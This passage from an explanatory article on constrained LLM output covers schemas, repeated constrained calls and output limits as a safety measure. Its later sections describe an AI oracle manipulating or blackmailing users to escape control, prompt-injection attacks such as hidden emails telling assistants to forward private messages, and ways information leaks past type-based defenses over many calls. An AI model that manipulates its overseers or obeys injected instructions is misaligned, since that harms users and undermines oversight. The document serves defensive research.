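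A schema with a middle value still needs an escape value. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) notes that "maybe" can be ambiguous in a survey and doesn't mean the same as choosing not to answer. For example, when GPT-5.5 described the invisible replies as "mixed", that answer meant people had expressed different opinions.

### Designing a schema for missing answers

The simplest change is to let each field hold null, which also makes errors easier to diagnose. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish fields that contain a value, fields that contain null and fields that are absent from the output. The model has invented something if it supplies a value when the correct answer is null, and it has missed something if it leaves out a field whose value is in the document. If an interface requires every field to be present, the model has to use null for anything it can't find, so a null also counts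 as a miss when the document contains a value.

Null doesn't explain why there is no answer. A status field can distinguish missing evidence from a question that doesn't apply or one the model declines to answer. The schema can then offer two kinds of object, one with an answer and one with a reason for its absence:

`{"status": "insufficient_evidence", "reason": "Nobody transcribed the call."}`

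This design resembles the object that Opus produced without being asked. Usman recommends training models to return such machine-readable refusals, which software can handle without mistaking them for a fault. A field for the relevant evidence should come before the status, because once the model has chosen "answered", the mask will force it to supply values. None of these studies tested this design under a mask.

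Closed fields are still useful for preventing invented names. In *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), Qwen3 32B answered 72 queries about factories by calling tools that needed the identifier of a machine or production line. Enforcing a fixed list of identifiers made it impossible for the model to invent one. Without the list, it produced plausible identifiers that didn't exist, such as "BOND-1" for a station called "S4".

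The comparison exaggerates the benefit of enforcement, because the model without the constraint never saw the valid identifiers. A valid identifier can also refer to the wrong machine. If the user asks about a machine that isn't on the list, the schema needs to allow a value such as `not_listed`, or the model will have to name a different machine.

Developers need to test escape values such as null on documents with and without the answer. A model that always returns null would get a perfect score if every test document lacked the answer, and tests where every document contained it wouldn't reveal that a model never returns null.

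### Confidence scores and outside checks

A developer could instead keep the closed field and add a number for the model's confidence. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares this with reading the probabilities of the permitted labels from the decoder, using eleven open models on five text-classification tasks with 3 to 151 labels.

The scores below measure how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.66 when the model wrote its confidence as a percentage in a JSON field after the label, and 0.62 when it wrote the confidence first. Label probabilities from the decoder scored about 0.76. These averages leave out the two smallest Llama models.

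Label probabilities are less informative when no label fits. Cook and Song rescale them to sum to 1 over the permitted labels, which is how "negative" reached 91% in the support-ticket example. A developer who controls the decoder could also record the feasible mass, which was 0.11% in that example. But a low feasible mass can also mean the model would have phrased a permitted answer differently, so it doesn't prove that the schema lacks the true answer.

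Another option is to let software outside the model decide whether to accept an answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that scores an answer on whether repeated answers agree, whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and how many of its words appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if the average score is below 0.45. On 50 questions, it never blocked a correct answer to an answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that it should have blocked, because the models consistently repeated one side.

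Instructing those two models to abstain when evidence was insufficient gave 98% accuracy, and adding the gate didn't improve it. The test used prose and older models. A gate based on agreement might also fail with a closed field, since a model that wrongly outputs "frustrated" once may do so every time. For the untranscribed call, it is more reliable for the company's software to check whether a transcript exists before asking the model about the customer's mood.

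## What can many constrained calls do together?

The software around a model can easily check for a transcript. It can also call the model many times and combine the answers, and the combined result can express much of what a schema rules out in a single call.

If each call conveys at most b bits, k calls convey at most k × b bits. Twenty yes/no answers have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to single out one item in a list of a million. The caller asks whether the item is in the first half of the list, discards the half that doesn't contain it, and repeats. The model only answers yes or no, so the caller has to supply the questions, store the answers and run the loop.

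The same method can get free text out of a yes/no interface. Each character of the 200-character note in the support-ticket example could be one of 64 symbols, so six yes/no answers are enough to pick it. With each question, the program sends the note so far and the symbols still possible for the next character. Without the note so far, every call would be about the first character. After 1,200 calls, the program has the whole note. It's less clear how good the note would be, since the model has to choose each character without writing out any reasoning first.

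### Ten answers from a stronger model

The value of each bit depends on the question. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions. Haiku first attempted a problem, then asked questions such as whether its approach to one step was correct, and revised its answer after each reply.

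On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, this got Haiku to the right answer 23% to 72% of the time on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, Haiku did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks when it answered its own questions. The table shows the percentage of these problems that Haiku solved, leaving out two sets with 15 problems or fewer, one of which produced the 72% figure.

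| Problems | Number | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Competition maths | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Python exercises | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

Much of the gain therefore came from the loop, which gave Haiku ten chances to revise its work. It is also hard to tell from the scores in the last column how much the ten bits helped, because Opus's questions can contain hints.

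Haiku's questions wasted most of the available information, recovering only 7% of the answers that Opus was able to work out. The answers to the competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and ten yes/no replies can distinguish 1,024 numbers. A program that asked whether the answer was at least 500, and then kept halving the range, could have recovered nearly every answer Opus worked out.

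### Keeping the working in the program

Repeated calls can also replace the reasoning that a closed field leaves no room for. To find out whether a driver can get from A to F on the earlier road map, a program can keep a list of the towns reached so far and ask the model to name one more town that a single road connects to the list. The answer is a closed field with the six towns and "none". The calls might go like this:

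| Call | Towns on the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | A, C | D |
| 3 | A, C, D | B |
| 4 | A, C, D, B | F |

Each answer carries less than three bits. The model never has to follow more than one road per call, so a bigger map just takes more calls. The program reports `true` once F is on the list, or `false` if the model answers "none" first.

### Simulating a universal computer

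A language model that reads a limited amount of text and uses greedy decoding has only finitely many possible inputs, so on its own it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory without changing its weights. He proved that repeated calls to the model could then simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm encoded on its tape.

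The machine he chose has 15 states, named A to O, and a tape of zeros and ones. The machine's current state and the symbol at its position on the tape determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

The external memory is a dictionary, a table of names and values. It holds the symbol at each position of the tape, the current position `i`, and a prompt for each state. An entry called `op` holds the prompt to use next. A short program then repeats these steps:

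1. It fetches the prompt in `op` and inserts the symbol at the current position.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with a line of assignments.
3. It uses regular expressions to find the assignments and carries them out in the memory.
4. It stops if `op` now contains "halt", and otherwise goes back to the start.

In state A, for example, the machine must write back the symbol it reads and move right. It then goes to state B if the symbol was 0, or stays in state A if it was 1. The prompt for A contains both outcomes and a condition for choosing between them. When the symbol is 0, the condition becomes `if 0==1`, which is false, so the correct reply is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. The program puts the prompt for B into `op`, writes 0 at the current position and moves right by adding 1 to `i`.

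There are only 29 different prompts, two for each state except F, which ignores the symbol. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model gave the right reply every time. Greedy decoding gives the same reply whenever the same prompt comes up, so every step of every computation will be right, however long it runs. This assumes the model is served identically each time and the memory can grow without limit.

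Schuurmans didn't mask the output, but the proof would still hold with a mask that allowed only the correct replies to these 29 prompts. A list of at most 29 strings is a closed field, and a choice from it conveys less than five bits. A grammar can therefore be very narrow without limiting what the whole system can compute.

The construction was fragile in practice. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable replies to conditions with an "else" branch.

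### Where the capability lies

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, object that the earlier proof's parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model". In that proof, the program decides which text is an assignment, updates the memory and looks up the next prompt.

The objection could go further. Suppose the memory stored the 29 correct replies under names such as A0 and A1. The program already replaces names in a prompt with their stored values, so it could use the state and the symbol to look up the right reply, and the model would then only have to repeat its prompt.

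In Schuurmans and colleagues' new construction, which has no parser, the model reads a short stretch at the front of a long string, its output is added to the end, and the stretch it reads moves along by one symbol. Computer scientists call this a Lag system and have known since 1963 that such systems can carry out any computation. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate the same 15-state machine. They also wrote a single system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

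This removes the parser, but something outside the network still has to store the string and move along it. An ordinary decoder wouldn't do this, because it adds each token directly after the text the model has just read. The system would be just as universal if a table with 2,027 entries replaced the model. Universality is therefore a property of the rules, the memory and the loop together, so it is weak evidence of what the model contributes.

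Combining many constrained calls is more useful when each step needs a model. Ordinary code can follow roads on a map without one, but it can't easily tell whether a customer's complaint describes a safety fault. A model can make that judgement, and a program can use thousands of such judgements even if each is only a "yes" or "no".

### How errors build up

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per step, it is about 0.004%. A 95% chance of finishing without an error would require 99.995% accuracy on each step.

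These figures are for the content of each answer, so guaranteeing a valid format doesn't improve them. The guarantee helps only with malformed replies, which a program can already detect and retry. Suppose that without a mask, 1% of replies are malformed and 0.1% are valid but wrong. A program that retries the malformed ones completes 1,000 steps without an error in 36% of runs. If a mask turned every malformed reply into a correct one, 37% of runs would succeed. If it turned them all into valid but wrong answers, about one run in 64,000 would succeed.

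The arithmetic applies only to tasks where each step depends on the one before and nothing corrects an error. A wrong letter in the 200-character note would just be a typo, and the model could carry on.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models in an earlier study failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the MAKER work. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

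It makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model reasons in ordinary text and ends with two short lines. The first gives the move, such as `move = [2, 2, 1]`, which moves disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1, and the second lists the disks on each peg after the move. The program puts these lines in the next prompt and discards the reasoning. There are never more than three legal moves, so the choice of move carries less than two bits of information.

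GPT-4.1 mini, the model they used, got 0.22% of steps wrong in a preliminary test. At that rate, a run with one reply per move would contain about 2,300 errors. MAKER instead samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a lead of two votes, this formula predicts about five wrong decisions over the whole puzzle, so the chance of a perfect run would be under 1%. With a lead of three, the chance is about 99%. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. A 30-disk puzzle takes about a billion moves, but a lead of four would be enough for a 95% chance of success.

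Meyerson and colleagues estimated the lead needed for a 95% chance of success with 20 disks, and the cost of achieving it, for several models. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Wrong replies per step | Lead needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
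| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | None | Not possible |

Voting can't correct Llama's answers, because none of them were right. Voting also works much better when each call makes only one move. The estimated cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, since two replies count as the same vote only if every move matches.

### Why the system discarded malformed replies

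Instead of using constrained decoding, MAKER threw away any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asked the model again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model broke the format, it had often become confused earlier in its reasoning. When they instead used a parser that repaired common formatting mistakes, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

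A mask on the two final lines would probably act like the repairing parser, since it would give a confused reply a valid ending. The program could then no longer detect some confused replies by their invalid endings, as it can with an unconstrained model. Nobody tested a mask in this experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The hardest step needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg from the wrong end, mistaking its bottom disk for the top one. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but listed the disks differently afterwards, so their votes went to different answers. In a yes/no field, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so very small outputs make it easier for wrong replies to outvote right ones.

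*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's voting as random repetition rather than deterministic checking. If most replies share a mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Showing each call only the current position keeps mistakes from building up in the model's context, as *LEAD* (2026) explains, but it also prevents the call from detecting that an earlier move was wrong.

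The experiment tested whether a model can carry out a known plan. The prompt told it to move the smallest disk on every other turn and to make the only other legal move on the turns between. A few lines of code could do the same. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the harder problem of finding a plan to future work. In a preliminary test, models split multiplication problems into smaller parts themselves and voted on each part. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

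### When the limit still holds

Some workflows call the model once and act on the answer. A mail filter might use a single call to check whether a message is spam, then delete or keep it. If the schema allows only `true` or `false`, the filter gets one bit and can't make a follow-up call when the message is ambiguous.

Making many calls doesn't help if nothing carries over between them. A filter that judges a million messages separately collects a million bits, but each message still gets only one call. The memory between calls can be physical instead of a database. If a model turns a heater on or off every minute and each prompt gives the current temperature, the room's temperature carries the effect of earlier answers into later prompts.

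A program might also store every answer but ask a fixed list of questions regardless of the replies. Twenty questions about the binary digits of an item's number can still identify one item in a million, and the program can send them all at once, but no call can build on the result of another. For the road map, the program could ask whether a road joins each pair of towns, but then it would have to find the route itself. If it only counts the answers or takes a majority vote, and the number of calls grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the map, the whole system can solve only problems in the same class as a single call.

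## Can limits on output make a general model safer?

Some researchers have proposed limiting a model's output as a safety measure. The idea is older than today's language models and began with oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that an oracle could do damage through its answers alone. If it were capable enough, it might use them to trick, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more control. In the worst case they consider, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one possible output would lead to its escape. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will choose such an output.

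The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers people have vetted in advance. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. If there are too many answers to vet individually, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that. The vetted list is a closed field, so a mask can enforce it regardless of the model's objective.

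### What the vetted list assumes and costs

The design assumes that people can recognise a dangerous answer and that the oracle optimises only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimised for later rewards could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations, and the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which works only if someone can check half an answer.

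The oracle also needs a score for each answer. If the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, the oracle could name the one whose shares will do best next week. With ten companies, it would get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 8/9 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. But investors might buy the shares because the oracle named them, which would make the prediction come true. The design therefore works best for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is right.

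All this makes the oracle much less useful. It can't write a proof, explain its choice or warn about a problem that nobody put on the list. Some answers are also expensive to score. If the question is which research project is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle for the difference between their results.

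Their alternative, the counterfactual oracle, can write longer answers because its design restricts the reward instead of the output. The oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, but it can answer only questions that the automatic system can score.

### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

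Most current work on output limits deals with a more immediate threat, prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and a model that reads the text follows them as if they came from the user. An assistant that can send email might then forward private messages to the attacker.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the assistant into two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

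When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has access to the tools.

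The drawback is that the privileged model can't make decisions based on text it hasn't read. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller passes the category on after checking that it belongs to the set. He still called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a compromised summary can trick the user into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

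Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a defence on this exception. Their quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a fixed list, and the providers' structured output modes enforce the schema. It reads public bug reports for a bug-fixing agent and returns details such as the file, line number and type of bug. For a shopping agent, it turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, so a review can produce only 121 different results, or just under 7 bits of information. The researchers report that no attacks succeeded in their three case studies.

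They argue that a number can't contain an instruction. That is true of a score from 0 to 10, but the unlimited whole numbers described earlier can encode text that the privileged model might decode. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason, and numbers need a limit too.

### How FIDES decides what may influence an action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches a security label to every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

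The planner, the model that chooses which tools to call, also has a label that covers everything it has read. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy lets the planner take an action with consequences only if it has read nothing untrusted, and lets it send data only to people allowed to read it. Reading one untrusted email could therefore block most later actions. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, as Willison's controller does, but leaves trusted data visible to the planner.

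The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about a hidden variable and specify the type of answer. Constrained decoding enforces the type, and FIDES adds it to the label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from Boolean (true/false) to enumeration to string. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence an action but not an untrusted string, because a Boolean gives an attacker at most one bit of influence.

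In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to read the top three emails and add a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request.

| Step | What happens | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email tool fetches three emails, which FIDES labels untrusted | A variable name |
| 2 | The quarantined model answers whether any email asks for a meeting | A variable name |
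| 3 | The planner opens that answer | `true` |
| 4 | The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants | A variable name |
| 5 | The planner passes those details to the calendar tool | The tool's reply |

The planner receives an untrusted value in step 3, so a policy that ignored types would block step 5, but one that accepts untrusted Booleans allows it.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages to an attacker, the quarantined model may attempt to forward them, but it has no email tool. In step 2 it can output only `true` or `false`, so the attacker can cause or prevent a calendar event but can't pass the instruction to the planner.

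The attacker has more influence over the event itself. The details in step 4 can include free text, and they go to the calendar tool without the planner reading them, so the attacker could use the hostile email to set the time and the participants. A stricter policy could require the details to be trusted as well, but that would block the task, since they have to come from an email.

The type label also doesn't count how many answers the planner has opened. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, combining two Booleans gives a result that is still labelled Boolean. A planner that has opened twenty untrusted Boolean answers therefore has the same label as one that has opened a single answer, although it may have received twenty times as much information. This is the same weakness as splitting a question between two oracles. The attacker is still limited to the questions the planner asks, but a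 running total of bits would better measure the attacker's influence.

### What the AgentDojo results test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 goals for attackers. They compared it with a basic planner that reads everything its tools return. The table counts successful attacks in runs with GPT-4o, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues judged weren't real successes. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, as an unweighted average of the four environments.

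| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0 | 60.8 |

With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack. Its task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's under the same checks with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1. Compared with the basic planner without checks, its rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

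The policy checks stopped the attacks, since successful attacks on the basic planner also fell to zero when the checks were on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues dismissed them after inspection. Across all the planners, the cases they dismissed included tool calls that the benchmark counted even though the policy had blocked them. They also excluded attacks that only changed the assistant's text, such as making it recommend a particular place to a traveller, because FIDES isn't designed to prevent those.

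The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, while a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

Most importantly, these results don't test the rule about types. The planner in the experiment didn't use constrained decoding, because Costa and colleagues found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. In about a fifth of the tasks, the planner has to decide what to do based on data it has retrieved, so a typed answer could help with some of them. But many of the banking tasks involve following instructions in a file, and a Boolean can't hold the account number for a payment.

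### Successors in 2026

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, argue that FIDES's exception for small values is hard to audit because, when the policy lets a Boolean through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was harmless or leaked a secret. They designed LLMBDA, a small programming language for agents that requires an explicit command to mark an untrusted value as trusted, so reviewers can find every exception in the code. They also wrote machine-checked proofs about what information can flow through any LLMBDA program. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMBDA resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

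Garby and colleagues also show how small leaks can add up in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. As Willison explains, CaMeL turns a user's request into a program and checks the data going into and out of each step. Whether CaMeL blocks a step can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. CaMeL runs programs inside a retry loop that its security checks don't cover, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to recover the whole secret.

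*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses typed answers more directly. When an agent needs to read an untrusted page, it starts a temporary child agent and fixes the schema for the reply before the child reads anything. For a support ticket, the schema might ask for a ticket number, a severity level and the affected component. Schemas can contain Booleans, closed lists, and numbers and arrays of limited size, but no free text. The system discards anything the child writes outside the schema.

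They tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks. None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the office benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks, but only 56.5% when it couldn't start child agents. This is some evidence that isolated reading makes a secure agent more useful. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the schema alone, because APPA's child agents can also return results in other ways.

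The 1,320 runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tests would be. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the office benchmark themselves, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a company with a commercial interest in such systems. They decided against using AgentDojo because they found leading models now resist its attacks without any defence.

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never sees the results. On AgentDojo, SPA with its information-flow checks reduced the success rate of attacks to zero. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. *ChainCaps* (2026) tries to make such rules more precise by recording where each value may go, such as one folder or one web address,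 instead of only marking it as secret or untrusted.

### A short answer can still be false

Restricting an answer to a type limits how much an attacker can convey, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Costa and colleagues print a log in which a user asks an assistant to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book it for four nights if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model returned `true`, the planner read that answer, and the assistant made the booking. A hostile review that changed the answer from `false` to `true` would have conveyed only one bit, but the user would have paid for a hotel they didn't want.

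Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from the attacks they try to prevent. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a compromised child agent can choose a false value that the schema allows, so whoever deploys the system must decide separately whether to trust it.

The limit is still useful because it makes the worst case easier to find. If the user's request and the trusted data stay the same, a field with N values gives the attacker at most N ways to influence what happens next. In the hotel example there are two, because the assistant either makes the booking or doesn't. The user has already chosen the hotel and the dates, so the worst case is an unwanted booking there. If a Boolean approved a million-pound transfer instead, the attacker would still control only one bit, but the worst case would be far more serious. A developer therefore has to limit the action as well as the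 answer, for example by fixing the recipient, capping the amount or asking the user to confirm.

Fixing the sequence of actions isn't enough either. In one of Girrens and Wang's examples, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent can follow the right plan and still pay the attacker.

If the planner can read a free-text field, the attacker can use that field to send it instructions. The sample attack in Costa and colleagues' introduction tells an assistant to send an email from the user's mailbox to an attacker. It is 87 characters long, so it would fit twice in the 200-character note from the earlier support-ticket example.

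A reasoning field creates the same risk, although it can make the quarantined model's answer more accurate. The controller can keep this benefit by deleting the reasoning and passing on only the closed field. It must also hold back refusal messages, which can bypass the schema.

The controller can enforce the limit without a mask by rejecting any reply that isn't on the list. This may be safer than a mask, because an invalid reply can reveal an attack, as a malformed reply was a sign of confusion in MAKER.

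### Does a narrow schema create a narrow service?

K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be many separate services instead of one agent with broad goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A general model that can only answer whether an email is spam looks like such a service, and we can compare it with a small classifier trained only to detect spam.

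| Situation | Small spam classifier | General model with a true/false schema |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends an ordinary email | Returns one bit | Returns one bit |
| An email contains instructions for the model | May return the wrong bit | May follow them and return the wrong bit |
| The operator removes the schema | Still only detects spam | Can write any text |
| A thief copies the weights | Gets a spam classifier | Gets a general model |

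The two are much the same to the caller, who can test either one on a set of labelled emails. Neither can return a virus or a persuasive essay. A service can also be narrow while drawing on broad knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation, a bounded task even though a good translator needs to know a lot about the world. A general model's knowledge might also help it recognise a new kind of spam that the small classifier would miss.

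The general model is arguably not narrow, because it still has its other abilities and one edit to the request makes them available again. An engineer might reasonably make that edit, for example by adding a text field so that users can see why the filter deleted an email. With the small classifier, the same change would require a different model.

The general model may also be easier to attack, because an attacker can write instructions to it in plain English. But as long as the schema stays in place and the model has no tools, a successful attack produces only a wrong bit, which a carefully worded email might also get from the small classifier.

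Whether the schema works as a safety measure therefore depends on who can change it. If a company fixes the schema on its own server, an outsider who sends an email can't remove it. The sender can cause at most one wrong bit per email, plus whatever action the company has attached to that bit. But if the caller writes the schema, as in the commercial interfaces described earlier, it doesn't protect the provider against misuse by that caller, who can ask for a free-text field. Even with a fixed true/false schema, callers who can choose the questions can extract a longer text over many calls. To prevent that, the provider would also have to restrict the questions or the number of calls.
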